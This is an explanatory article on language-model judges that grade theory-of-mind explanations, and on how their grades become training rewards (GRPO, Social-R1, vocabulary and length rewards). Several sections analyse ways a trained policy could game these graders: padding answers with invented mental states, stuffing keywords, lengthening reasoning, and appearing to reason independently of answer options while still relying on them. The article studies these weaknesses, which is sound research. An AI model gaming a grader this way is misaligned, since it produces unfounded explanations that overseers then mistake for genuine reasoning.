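# Language-model judges that grade free-text explanations of another agent's mental states

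## What is being graded, and who grades it?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want, feel or intend, and to use this to explain or predict what they do. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 paper on whether chimpanzees have it, and developmental psychologists have since built many tests of it for children. Researchers now give the same kinds of test to large language models. Some of these tests require a free-text explanation, in which the model writes in its own words why a character did something. No simple rule can grade such an answer, so researchers often use a second language model, known as a model judge. They use its grades to compare models on benchmarks, which are standard test sets, and developers can also use the grades as the reward in training.

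The judge grades a mental-state attribution, a claim that a particular agent has a particular belief, desire, emotion or intention. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes one common sense of theory of mind as a mapping from an agent's observed actions to the mental states that caused them. It distinguishes this mapping from the computation a person or model uses to get from the actions to the mental states. A judge that reads an explanation sees only the output of the mapping. If two models write the same sentence, they should get the same mark, even if one followed who heard what and the other reproduced a stock phrase from its training data.

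### Choosing an answer and explaining one

*CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) turns a picture-booklet test for children into a benchmark of 591 short stories with 1,976 questions. In one story, Leo tells his mother in a toy shop that he wants a red race car, and she goes to queue at the till. While she waits, he sees a blue robot and shouts that he wants that instead, but the shop is noisy and she does not hear him. The cashier tells her that the red cars are sold out. She feels bad, notices a pile of blue robots on the counter and buys one so that Leo still has a present. She hands him the bag and apologises because the shop "was completely out of the toy you asked for".

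The story comes with two kinds of question. One is which toy the mother thinks Leo wants, the car or the robot. A fixed rule can grade the answer, and a random guess is right half the time. The other is why she says what she says to Leo. The reference answer, which the benchmark accepts as correct, is that she did not hear him ask for the robot, still thought he wanted the car, and found no cars left. People can word this explanation in many ways, and a rule that looks for matching words would miss most of them.

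In people, choosing the right answer is only loosely related to explaining it well. Andersen, Rimvall and colleagues (2022), in *A psychometric investigation of the multiple-choice version of Animated Triangles Task*, showed 1,546 Danish adolescents short silent animations of two triangles. The adolescents described each clip aloud and then picked its type from a list: no interaction, physical interaction or mental interaction. On the clips in which one triangle tries to influence the other's mind, the choice scores and the description scores correlated at only about 0.10 to 0.20. In one of these clips, 97% chose "mental interaction", but only 33% described the triangles' behaviour in mental terms. The correlations were probably weak partly because both scores had low internal consistency and nearly everyone chose correctly. An earlier web study of 285 adults, which Andersen and colleagues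 cite, found correlations of 0.26 to 0.48, which are still too low for a multiple-choice score to replace a graded explanation.

Models show the same gap, at least in single cases. Chen and colleagues also tested models on the original children's booklet. In one story, a girl asks her father for the big cookie, but from where he stands he can see only the small and medium ones. Meta's LLaMA-4-Maverick correctly predicted that he would pack the medium cookie. Asked why, it replied that the girl's mother had said to take the middle one, which is not in the story. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite case in a test of irony. Asked whether a speaker believed their own remark, GPT models occasionally began with "yes" and then explained that the speaker did not believe it. The researchers graded only the explanation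 in those answers.

### Four answers and the marks they would get by hand

The four answers below are invented illustrations and do not come from CoMMET or any model. The question is why Leo's mother says that the shop was out of the toy he asked for.

- **Answer A (short and supported):** "She did not hear Leo ask for the robot, so she still thinks he wants the red car, and the cars were sold out."
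- **Answer B (fluent but unfounded):** "She feels guilty about letting her son down, and she sees in his disappointment a chance to teach him that patience matters more than getting what one wants at once."
- **Answer C (answer A, padded):** "She did not hear Leo ask for the robot, so she still thinks he wants the red car, and the cars were sold out. She is ashamed of failing him in front of the cashier, and she is afraid that he will hold it against her."
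- **Answer D (answer A, with stated uncertainty):** "She did not hear Leo ask for the robot, so she probably still thinks he wants the red car, and the cars were sold out. The story never states what she believes, so this is an inference."

Psychologists have marked answers like these by hand for some thirty years, most often with the Strange Stories test that Francesca Happé published in 1994. Its vignettes involve a lie, a bluff, a joke or a misunderstanding, and the person taking the test has to explain why a character said or did something. Some versions score the choice and the explanation separately. *Promoting Mentalizing in Pupils by Acting on Teachers* (Valle, Massaro and colleagues, 2016) gave 0 or 1 for a comprehension question and 0, 1 or 2 for the justification. *Theory of Mind impairment in childhood narcolepsy type 1* (Veneruso, Del Sette and colleagues, 2024) defines the longer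 scale: 0 for a wrong answer or "don't know", 1 for a partly correct or implicit answer, and 2 for a full and explicit one. On this scale, Answer A gets 2. An answer that stopped at "because the cars were sold out" would get 1 at most, since it leaves the mother's belief unstated.

Tests use standard scores but define them differently. The scheme in *Narrative abilities of autistic and non‐autistic adolescents* gives 1 point to a factual answer with no explicit mental state, so the sold-out answer keeps its point. Kovatchev, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *What is on your mind?*, give 0 to any answer that doesn't refer to a mind. *What Do You Have in Mind?*, a survey of such tests, describes a version in which full marks require both a thought and a feeling. Read literally, that rule would take a point from answer A. A rater who looked for a feeling without checking it against the story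 would give that point to answer C.

The rubric's wording matters most for answer B. Kovatchev and colleagues' score of 0 also covers "inappropriate mindreading given the context", and B fits that description even though it talks about guilt and lessons. The story does mention that the mother feels bad, which gives the guilt some support, so a generous rater might give B a 1. But nothing in the story supports the lesson in patience, and B doesn't mention the missed shout, which is what the question is about.

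The mark for C depends on whether raters treat it as several answers or as one. When a child gave several answers at once, Kovatchev and colleagues' raters scored the best of them, which would give C a 2. A rater who read C as one explanation with some inappropriate parts would give it 1. Answer D would normally get 2, though hedging can lose marks under a strict scheme. In a test about unintentionally offensive remarks, Strachan and colleagues asked whether the speaker knew the relevant fact and counted only a plain "no" as correct. GPT-4 tended to reply that the story did not give enough information, and lost the mark. When asked instead which explanation was more likely, it picked the right one.

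Human raters can learn to apply such fine distinctions consistently. In a silent-film clip that Kovatchev and colleagues used, two men hide inside coats when a woman knocks at the door. "They didn't want the woman to find them" got 2 points, "they didn't want the woman to see them" got 1, and "they weren't supposed to be there" got 0. After training, the raters agreed with the test's developer on 94.4% of a held-out set. But grading by hand is slow, and this collection alone has 11,311 answers. Kovatchev and colleagues also warn that even trained raters come to apply a scheme differently over the years.

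### The kinds of model grader

Four kinds of automatic grader are in use for free text, and they differ mostly in the information they are given.

| Grader | What it sees | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with a reference answer | The question, the new answer and an accepted answer; sometimes the story | Right or wrong, or points |
| Judge with a rubric only | The question, the new answer and written criteria; usually the story | Points, sometimes with reasons |
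| Pairwise judge | The question and two answers; usually the story | The better answer, or a tie |
| Trained reward model | The question and one answer; the story if it is part of the prompt | A single number |

Grading is easiest when the judge has a reference answer, because it only has to compare meanings. Chen and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, in this way after checking it against human experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) likewise describes two model raters that received the correct answers to Strange Stories items. The raters agreed with each other about 86% to 100% of the time, so they were consistent, but this doesn't show whether a person would have agreed with either. A judge given the toy-shop reference should reject B, which doesn't mention the missed shout. C is harder to grade because it contains everything in the reference,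 and a reference answer doesn't specify what an explanation must leave out.

The last question of the toy-shop story is why Leo is surprised when he opens the bag and finds the robot. Models most often went wrong by answering that Leo believed his mother did not know he had changed his mind, when in fact he assumed she had heard him. The human reviewers therefore required an answer to say that Leo did not expect the robot, and rejected any answer that claimed he knew his mother had missed his shout.

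A rubric can state both parts. *Silico-centric Theory of Mind* (2024) gives the prompt for such a judge. Separate instances of a model each receive sixteen answers with a rubric for every question, and award 0, 1 or 2 points according to meaning, not form. How well this works depends on how specific the rubric is. B would meet the criterion "Explains the apology by the mother's state of mind" but not "Identifies that the mother did not hear the second request". Writing the second criterion, however, requires working out the answer first, which makes the rubric a reference answer.

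A pairwise judge needs neither, because it only has to prefer one answer to the other. If B is compared with "I don't know", B may well win, and nothing in the result marks it as unfounded. Developers usually train a reward model on many verdicts of this kind, from people or from a judge, so that it gives the preferred answer a higher score. The reward model need not give reasons, and it normally has no reference answer.

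In an older experiment, Kovatchev and colleagues trained several small models on their hand-marked answers. The best, DistilBERT, was not given the story or the film, but it reproduced the human mark for 91% of answers when given the question and the answer, and for 89% when given the answer alone. With only eleven questions and thousands of marked answers to train on, a model can learn which phrases earn points without access to anything that would justify them. Experts reviewed a sample of DistilBERT's mistakes and found that 46% involved unusual answers and 23% involved mental-state language that was inappropriate or went beyond the material. They did not report how many of these marks were too high and how many were too low.

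### True, supported and well written

An explanation can be true of the agent, supported by the evidence, or well written. These are separate properties, but a single grade can mix them.

In the toy-shop story, the narrator settles what is true by stating that the mother did not hear. Without that statement, the judge would have only what a bystander in the shop could see and hear. A would still be the best-supported answer, but it could be false, because the mother might have heard Leo and be planning a surprise. B could happen to be true if she uses sold-out toys to teach patience, but it would still be unfounded because nothing in the scene points to it. A benchmark has a reference answer to stand in for the truth, but an ordinary conversation has none, so there a judge can check only how well the evidence supports an attribution.

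Good writing can hide a lack of support, as in B. An answer can also be too poorly written to show what the writer understood. When Chen and colleagues gave their stories to eight adult volunteers, some of the "why" answers were too brief for full credit. One volunteer, who may have fully understood the story, wrote only that a character wanted to show his drawing and left out that the drawing was in the yellow folder.

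Psychologists who work with the triangle animations deal with this by using more than one scale. Andersen and colleagues scored each description separately for appropriateness (how accurately it captures the plot) and intentionality (how much mental life it attributes to the triangles). A good description of triangles that drift at random should score low on intentionality. *Windows to the Social Mind* (2025) describes a version that also scores answer length separately.

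Adding the scales together brings the problem back. *Theory of Mind Mediates the Association Between Autistic Traits and Social Isolation* (2025) reports a total to which each clip contributes 0 to 2 points for appropriateness, 0 to 5 for intentionality and 0 or 1 for describing a mental state at all. The scale is for triangles, so applying it to the toy shop is a stretch, but it illustrates the problem. The top intentionality level is for acting to change another's mental state, which is what B claims the mother is doing, so B would get 5. A describes her as acting on what she takes Leo to want, which is worth 4. With the other points added, A gets 7 out of 8 and B gets 6, even though B scores 0 for appropriateness.

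### From a grade to a training signal

When researchers use grades for training, they must reduce the assessment of each answer to one number, the reward. Training adjusts the model, called the policy, so that answers with a high reward become more likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to the same question and the judge grades each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each grade and, in the standard version, divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the advantage, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

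Suppose the policy writes answers A to D, and the judge gives 2 points each to A and C, 0 to B, and 1 to D because D hedges. The average score is 1.25, and the standard deviation is about 0.83.

| Answer | Grade | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A, short and supported | 2 | +0.90 |
| B, fluent but unfounded | 0 | −1.51 |
| C, padded with invented feelings | 2 | +0.90 |
| D, with stated uncertainty | 1 | −0.30 |

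D is a sound answer, but it scores below its group's average, so training moves the policy away from it. If the other three had all scored 0, D's grade of 1 would have given it an advantage of about +1.73. C scores the same as A. Basic GRPO applies one advantage to the whole answer, so it applies equally to the mother's invented shame and the correct explanation before it.

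## How does a judge's grade become a training reward?

In the GRPO example, a single judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. Developers often combine several scores, some from judges and some from fixed rules, and the formula they choose determines how much an unfounded attribution lowers the reward. Wu, Lei and colleagues describe one such formula in *Social-R1* (2026) in enough detail to work through. They trained two open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 700 multiple-choice questions about what story characters believe, want, feel or intend.

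For each question, the policy writes out its reasoning and then picks an option. A fixed rule can check the option, but a model can pick the right one by matching words and then invent a justification, which Wu and colleagues call "answer-driven backfilling". They therefore grade the reasoning too. Like the explanation in the toy-shop question, this reasoning is free text about mental states, but the policy writes it to reach an answer, while the toy-shop explanation is the answer.

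### Five scores

| Score | What computes it | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A fixed rule | Reasoning and answer inside the required tags |
| Answer | A fixed rule | The option in the answer key |
| Structure | GPT-4o with a rubric | Four stages of reasoning in the right order |
| Content | A trained reward model | Cues, mental states and goals that fit the story |
| Length | A fixed formula | Moderate length and little repetition |

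The answer score is a verifiable reward, meaning a fixed rule computes it from a known answer. The structure score comes from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which judges using only a rubric. Its prompt lists four stages: pick out the social cues, infer mental states from them, identify the character's goal, and draw a conclusion. GPT-4o returns a number from 0 to 1 without giving reasons. The prompt instructs it to ignore whether the answer is correct, and to lower the score if the reasoning mentions the options too early, works backwards from an answer, skips a stage, or goes in circles.

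These penalties all concern the order of the steps. If the policy's reasoning about the toy shop includes, at the second stage, an invented claim that Leo's mother wants to teach him patience, it breaks none of the listed rules. GPT-4o could still mark it down, because the prompt also includes a general instruction to check whether the reasoning genuinely analyses the situation, but the content score is the main check on such inventions.

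### How the content model learned to grade

Wu and colleagues built the content model in five steps:

1. They saved copies of the policy at ten points in a training run, and each copy wrote six pieces of reasoning for each of the 700 questions, which gave 42,000 candidates.
2. They gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, each story together with its correct answer, and o3 wrote a reference for each of the four stages.
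3. GPT-5 compared the candidates with these references and scored them from 0 to 1.
4. The scores yielded 20,000 pairs of a better and a worse piece of reasoning, a dataset called SocialPairs-20K.
5. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned from the pairs to give the better piece a higher score.

GPT-5's rubric sets lower score limits for earlier mistakes. Missing or invented cues cap the score at 0.2, a wrong reading of a character's mind caps it at 0.5, and a weak link between goal and action caps it at 0.7. Reasoning that overlooked the noise in the toy shop could therefore score at most 0.2, even if the rest was sound. Many pairs also compare good reasoning with reasoning that reached the right option but scored 0.6 or less. From these pairs, the content model can learn not to favor a bad explanation just because its answer is correct.

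During training, the content model is given the story, the question, the options and the reasoning, but no reference. On 2,000 new pairs made in the same way, it chose the intended one 89.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure measures how well it reproduces GPT-5's comparisons with o3's references, so it can't reveal errors in the references. Some pairs also compare o3's own writing with the policy's, and the model may do well on those partly by detecting o3's style. A smaller but more informative check used 200 pairs judged by experts. The model agreed with the experts on 87.5% of them, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way.

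Because o3 saw the correct answer before writing each reference, it could justify an answer it already had, which is the habit Wu and colleagues want to train out of the policy. This matters most on questions that o3 would have got wrong. Without the answers, it scored only 59% on ToMBench-Hard, the 800-question benchmark from which the training questions come. GPT-5 then checks the policy's output for cues that are missing from the reference, so it could treat a sound observation that o3 left out as an invention. GPT-5's prompt also describes the references as human-annotated, although o3 wrote them.

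One of Wu and colleagues' own examples seems to have an answer that its story doesn't support. Isabella loves rainforests and wildlife, while her mother prefers museums and historic districts. Isabella invites Ethan on a trip, and the story doesn't describe his tastes. According to the answer key, she most likely invites him on a museum tour. In a similar question, a lawyer invites a painter whose tastes the story does describe, and the keyed answer matches the painter's tastes. The writer of the Isabella question probably meant her guest to be her mother.

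DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, chose the rainforest and was marked wrong. The trained 8B model chose the museum, explaining that Isabella might be trying to accommodate her mother's interests as well as her own. Nothing in the story supports that explanation. But a model asked to explain why the museum is correct would have to write something similar, and a content model trained on that explanation would learn to reward it.

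### Computing one reward

The five scores combine as follows:

total = format × [2 × answer + τ × (w × structure + w × content)] × length

The weight w starts at 1 and rises during training, so the answer dominates at first and the reasoning counts for more later. The factor τ scales both reasoning scores. Wu and colleagues use the same letter for a repetition threshold of 0.1. It is unclear whether τ is also 0.1 here, so the example below uses both 1 and 0.1.

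Suppose the question is which toy Leo's mother thinks he wants, and training has just begun, so w is 1. The policy writes three pieces of reasoning in the correct format. Each is 600 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), which gives it a length score of 0.98. The structure and content scores are invented for this example, which assumes that the content score also runs from 0 to 1.

| Reasoning | Answer | Structure | Content | Total, τ = 1 | Total, τ = 0.1 |
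|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the story, slightly untidy | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| Tidy, with an invented lesson in patience | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.24 | 2.09 |
| Tidy, but picks the robot | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

The answer score separates the wrong choice from the two right ones, but it can't separate the supported reasoning from the invented lesson. Only the content score ranks the supported reasoning higher here, since the structure score is slightly higher for the invented lesson. If the content model mistakenly gave the invented lesson 0.9 as well, the invented lesson would rank first.

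Such a mistake can still matter when the smaller value of τ shrinks the gap between the two to 0.04, because GRPO compares answers only within a group, which in Social-R1 has five members. If all five pick the right option and have similar lengths, the answer score and τ both cancel out when standard GRPO computes the advantages, which then depend entirely on the two reasoning scores. This should happen more often as the policy improves and more groups contain only right answers.

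### The length gate

The length score is the product of a repetition penalty and a length gate. For reasoning of L tokens, the gate is

gate(L) = σ((L − 400) / 50) × σ((2,500 − L) / 50)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The bounds of 400 and 2,500 come from the lengths that strong reasoning models produced, and the 50 sets how gradually the gate opens and closes.

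| Tokens | Gate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0.12 |
| 400 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.88 |
| 600 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 2,300 | 0.98 |
| 2,500 | 0.50 |
| 2,600 | 0.12 |

Because the gate multiplies everything else, it sharply reduces the reward for short reasoning. With τ = 1, the supported reasoning in the example would earn 0.44 at 300 tokens, less than half of what the wrong answer earns at 600. Between roughly 600 and 2,300 tokens, extra length lowers the reward by almost nothing, so the policy could make the supported reasoning nearly four times as long without losing any reward if the other scores stayed the same.

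The repetition penalty catches only padding that repeats the same wording. It applies when more than 10% of the word sequences are repeats, and at 20% it cuts the reward to about 45%. A policy that says the same thing over and over would lose most of its reward, but it could avoid the penalty by giving Leo's mother a new feeling in every sentence. The content model may score this kind of padding slightly lower, since some of its training pairs rank short reasoning from late in training above long reasoning from early on.

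A developer who wanted to grade explanations directly would need different bounds. Answer A, the short and supported explanation of the mother's apology, is about 30 tokens long, so this gate would leave it with less than a thousandth of its reward.

### What the extra scores achieved

Wu and colleagues tested what each score contributes by running ablations, which are training runs that leave out one part of the method. They evaluated every version on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the overall scores they report.

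| Rewards used | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0.5822 | 0.5877 |
| Answer only | 0.6332 | 0.7004 |
| All except length | 0.6750 | 0.7011 |
| All except structure | 0.6659 | 0.7042 |
| All except content | 0.6516 | 0.7016 |
| All | 0.6880 | 0.7270 |

The answer score alone accounts for about four-fifths of the total improvement in the 8B model and about half in the 4B model. Leaving out any one of the other three scores drops the 8B model almost to the level it reaches when trained on the answer score alone. Either those three scores help only in combination, or part of the difference is noise.

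Most of the 8B model's gain over answer-only training comes from two of the eight benchmarks. On the 100-question test set of ToMBench-Hard, the score rises from 0.504 to 0.628. That score is an average over six categories of unequal size, so seven questions about knowledge count as much as 39 about intentions. The number of correct answers rises from 56 to 68. On Hi-ToM, which tests nested beliefs such as "Anna thinks that Ben thinks", the score rises from 0.623 to 0.708.

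Without the length score, the 8B model's reasoning was about three and a half times as long as under the full reward, and its Hi-ToM score fell to 0.627. So the longer reasoning did not help with nested beliefs. The extra length can't be attributed to the judges alone, because this run also kept the answer score, and reinforcement learning can lengthen reasoning without any judge.

The structure judge changed how the policy writes. After answer-only training, the 8B model often referred to the answer options more than five times in the first quarter of its reasoning. With the full reward, it hardly mentioned them until the end. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model now reasons independently of the options. But the judge's prompt penalises early mentions of the options, and a policy can learn to avoid mentioning them early while still relying on them.

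All eight benchmarks are multiple choice, so their scores do not directly measure the quality of free-text explanations. The closest evidence is an audit in which people checked the reasoning on 80 items, stage by stage. Strong comparison models picked out the right cues more than 80% of the time, but their success rate fell by nearly 25 points when they had to infer mental states from those cues. The fully trained 8B model interpreted the cues correctly in 62 items (77.5%), against 57 (71.3%) for the version trained without the content score. This five-item difference could easily be chance. The goals stage also differed by five items. The results favor the content score, as Wu and colleagues hoped, but the audit is too small to establish that the score makes attributions better supported.

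Their main case study is less encouraging. Grimmo, a robot in an underground world, has never seen the sky or a human, and one day he starts spinning on the spot to imitate something. According to the answer key, he may be imitating a glowing mushroom spinning in the wind. The fully trained model chose this answer, with the explanation that air currents might make the mushrooms spin, though there is no wind or moving mushroom in the story. The version trained without the content score correctly noted that the story describes no such movement, but then chose the rotation of a planet, which Grimmo could never have seen. Both responses go beyond the story, although Wu and colleagues present the first as grounded in evidence.

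### Other ways to use a grade

*ZenGen* (2026) also uses graded answers to train models for social reasoning. It combines supervised fine-tuning on example answers, on-policy distillation (in which a stronger model guides the policy on text the policy wrote itself) and reinforcement learning with rubrics. Its best model had the highest average score on five social-reasoning benchmarks among the models compared. This result reflects all three methods together, so it doesn't show how much the rubrics contributed.

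In discussing benchmarks, the report warns that a single overall score can credit a model for being agreeable or cautious when it has misread who knows what. For its own benchmark, SoMBench, the team therefore specified in advance, for each type of task, what evidence the story must supply and which wrong reading a fluent but socially weak model would be likely to give. A rubric for the toy shop could likewise list the lesson in patience as an error, though this would help only with errors that the rubric's writer had foreseen.

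A grade can also shape training before there is any reward, by deciding which examples the policy learns from. For *Benchmarking Dynamic Affective Reasoning*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) collected 36,908 video segments with explanations of why a viewer would feel a particular emotion. One model wrote the explanations, and two others graded them on five criteria, including whether the objects and actions mentioned appear in the video and whether the event is enough to cause the emotion. Explanations with low grades went back for rewriting. If both judges miss an unfounded explanation, it enters the dataset as an example to imitate.

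### Rewards for vocabulary and length

Some designs pay directly for features of the text. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass*, trained a model to reason about emotions in video, sound and text. Their reward has four parts:

total = 0.4 × structure + 1.0 × content + 0.1 × process + 1.0 × consistency

The structure score is the share of required headings that appear in the right order, and the content score is the final answer's score on the task's usual measure. To compute the process score, a program counts how many different words from a list of theory-of-mind terms, such as "belief", "intention" and "desire", appear in the reasoning, then divides the count by a constant and caps the result at 1. Until the score reaches the cap, each new word from the list raises it, though repeats don't, even if the evidence doesn't support the claim the word appears in.

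A model judge sets the consistency score, giving 1.0 if the reasoning contradicts neither itself nor the input, and 0.1 otherwise. This penalises clear errors, such as the claim that Leo's mother heard him ask for the robot. The unsupported claim about a lesson in patience would pass, because it contradicts nothing in the story. If it added a new word from the list, such as "intention", it would also raise the process score.

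Luo and colleagues kept the weight on vocabulary low to discourage keyword stuffing. As with τ in Social-R1, however, a low weight offers less protection than it seems to. It limits the effect of vocabulary only when the answers' other scores differ. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct, well structured and free of contradictions. Four of them use five words from the list, the other four use three, and the constant is 10. The total rewards are then 2.45 and 2.43. Standard GRPO turns these into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if four answers had been right and four wrong.

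Luo and colleagues also tested other weights for the vocabulary reward. The average benchmark score was 63.99 without the reward, 64.70 with a weight of 0.1, 63.65 with 0.3 and 62.31 with 0.5. They attribute the decline to the model prioritizing keywords over correct reasoning. That is plausible, but the comparison includes only benchmark scores, not counts of keywords or unfounded attributions.

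Two of the 24 tasks require free-text explanations, one of why someone feels an emotion and the other of why people laughed, and a language model grades both. After training, the score rose from 48.7 to 72.3 on the first task and from 49.2 to 72.5 on the second. The content reward uses each task's usual measure, so a model judge presumably graded these explanations in training as well as in the test. If so, the scores could have risen because the explanations improved or only because the policy learned what the judge accepts.

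Zhang and colleagues penalize long outputs less severely than Social-R1 does. Outputs of up to 1,200 tokens keep the full length score, 1,600 tokens keep 37% of it, and 2,400 or more keep none. The length score contributes at most 0.3 to a structure score with a maximum of 1, so a long output can lose at most 0.3 for its length. Short outputs are not penalized. The reference explanations average 119 words, and a typical video has two or three segments, so the policy can add a lot of padding before the penalty begins.

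*From Stimuli to Minds* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a bonus to outputs that are much shorter or much longer than the recent average, provided their answers score above average. Once its answers meet that condition, the policy can get the bonus by extending its reasoning. The only check on the added text is a penalty for repeated four-word sequences.

This design uses a fixed rule instead of a judge. The rule grades an answer by its F1 score, which combines the share of the answer's words found in the reference answer with the share of the reference's words found in the answer. This works for one-word answers such as "proud" or "worried", but it fails for explanations. If the reference is "She still thinks he wants the car", the false answer "She still thinks he wants the robot" shares six of its seven words and scores 0.86, while the correct answer "As far as she knows, Leo's choice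 is the car" scores 0.38.

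## How closely do model judges agree with human raters?

Human raters sometimes disagree, so no judge can match all of them. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, coders gave the same mark on over 95% of items overall, but on just over 88% for the Strange Stories, the test with the lowest agreement. The Strange Stories are also the test in the set most similar to the toy-shop question. A judge that matched a human rater's mark 88% of the time on such questions would be doing about as well as a second human rater.

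Whether 88% agreement is good also depends on how many of the answers are right, because two raters who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time, whatever the answers say.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose people accept 90 of 100 explanations and a judge accepts all 100. They agree on 90%, yet the judge has not told a single good answer from a bad one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

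kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept its own acceptance rate but assigned verdicts at random. In this example it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than chance.

The table compares this judge with two others that also agree with people on 90 of 100 answers.

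| People accept | Judge accepts | Both accept | Agreement | Kappa | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 90 | 90% | 0 | 100% |
| 50 | 60 | 50 | 90% | 0.80 | 20% |
| 50 | 40 | 40 | 90% | 0.80 | 0% |

Kappa doesn't measure a judge's false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts as correct. Both judges have a kappa of 0.80, but the one that accepts 60 answers passes ten that people rejected, while the one that accepts 40 rejects ten that people accepted. Leniency is the tendency to accept answers that careful human raters would reject. In training, a lenient judge rewards the policy for wrong answers, including unfounded attributions, so a developer needs to know the direction of a judge's errors as well as their number.

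Trained people can reach high kappas on explanations of this kind. Kovatchev and colleagues' raters and the test's developer had a kappa of 0.91, calculated with a version of the statistic for more than two raters. Devine, Kovatchev and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Systems for Automated Measurement*, used the same two tests, the Strange Stories and the silent films. They report Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that can treat a 0 against a 2 as a worse disagreement than a 1 against a 2. Alpha between their two raters ranged from 0.85 to 1.00, depending on the question. They measured it on 330 answers straight after training, and after that only one rater scored each answer.

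### Graders of people's answers

Automatic graders are useful to psychologists because their tests produce thousands of short explanations. Kovatchev and colleagues made an early attempt in 2020 with DistilBERT, and Devine and colleagues then tried the same kind of model on answers from a new group of children. Wang, Dsouza and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Scoring of an Open-Response Measure of Advanced Mind-Reading*, used large language models to score a harder test for adolescents and adults. *TrAIngles* scores Italian descriptions of the triangle animations. Poglitsch, Reiss and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for autism*, used GPT-4o to mark answers from a game for practising social skills.

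Only some of these graders had already been trained on the kind of marks used to test them. Fine-tuning on human marks means training a model further to reproduce them.

| Study | Answers | Standard | Fine-tuned on that standard? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kovatchev and colleagues | 11,311 from children aged 7 to 14 | Marks by trained raters | Yes | 91% |
| Devine and colleagues | From 1,020 children aged 8 to 13 | Marks by trained raters | Yes, on marks for other children's answers | Mean alpha 0.86 |
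| Wang and colleagues | From 1,733 people aged 13 to 30 | Marks by trained coders, with a lead coder settling disputes | Tested without and with | 89.4% without; 92.8% with, kappa 0.83 |
| *TrAIngles* | About 11,000 from 581 people aged 8 to 81 | Human ratings | Yes | Above 0.80 on several measures, including kappa |
| Poglitsch and colleagues | From 21 people, up to 50 points each | Averaged marks by four psychologists | No | Not reported answer by answer |

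Devine and colleagues' result is stronger evidence than Kovatchev and colleagues' because the children in the test came from different schools in another part of England. But the eleven questions were the same, so the model could still use phrases that had earned points before. An older method based on the frequencies of words and letter sequences reached an alpha of only 0.57.

After allowing for measurement error, the study also found that the model's marks were not detectably higher or lower on average than the human marks. The model can't have been rewarding every mention of a mental state, because the children mentioned one in about four of every five Strange Stories answers, whether or not it fitted the story, but earned only a little over half the available points. Errors could still cancel out in the average, for example if a model gave too many marks to inventive answers and too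 few to unusually worded ones.

High accuracy can also hide poor performance on the rarer marks. On one Strange Stories question, Kovatchev and colleagues' DistilBERT was 94% accurate, but its macro-F1, which weights the three possible marks equally, was only 0.80. Their experts judged 23% of the mistakes they reviewed to be reasonable differences of opinion, such as an ambiguous answer that could earn either 1 or 2.

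### A harder test

Wang and colleagues collected ten true stories from people aged 17 and 18, and used each author's account of the characters' mental states as the standard for correct answers. In one story, the author visits a noisy Halloween attraction. She has sensory needs, so she walks around with her fingers in her ears and feels self-conscious. An actor playing a ferryman notices, hands her some earplugs and carries on in his raspy voice. The question is why she appreciated that he stayed in character.

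The coding scheme accepts the answer that he helped her without drawing attention to her needs, but rejects the answer that he kept the experience immersive for everyone. The rejected answer sounds sensible for the scene but misses what mattered to her. Grading it correctly is closer to the problem of unfounded attributions than grading an answer that is obviously irrelevant.

GPT-4o received the story, the question and the coding scheme, and without fine-tuning it matched the human mark 89.4% of the time. A grader that always gave the more common mark for each question would match about 64% of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 marked answers, 50 for each story, GPT-4o matched the human mark 92.8% of the time.

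But RoBERTa-large, a much smaller and older model, did almost as well with far less information. Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy for each question and showed it only the answer, without the story, the question or the scheme. It matched the human mark 92.0% of the time, although, like DistilBERT, it could not check an attribution against the evidence.

Wang and colleagues do not report false-positive rates, but they can be estimated from the reported accuracies. Only 16.1% of participants answered the fifth question correctly, so a grader that rejected every answer would be about 84% accurate. GPT-4o without fine-tuning scored 87.3%, only about three points higher. Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, scored 43.9%, so it must have accepted between nearly half and about two-thirds of the wrong answers. The lower figure applies if it recognised none of the correct answers, and the higher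 if it recognised all of them. These bounds assume that the test answers had about the same mix of right and wrong as the full set.

Fine-tuning on human marks raised Llama's accuracy on that question to 90.6%, so this training can correct a severe bias, at least for questions the model has trained on. GPT-4o showed no such pattern before fine-tuning. It was 95.9% accurate on the ninth question, which only 20.8% of participants got right.

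Wang and colleagues also conclude that the fine-tuned GPT-4o was more reliable than two of their trained coders. All four coders had reached a kappa above 0.7 with the lead coder after at least 14 hours of training each. Spot checks later showed that two had drifted in how they applied the scheme to certain questions. GPT-4o re-marked the affected answers, and the lead coder resolved any disagreements between it and the original coder. In six of nine comparisons, GPT-4o's kappa with the lead coder was higher than the human coder's.

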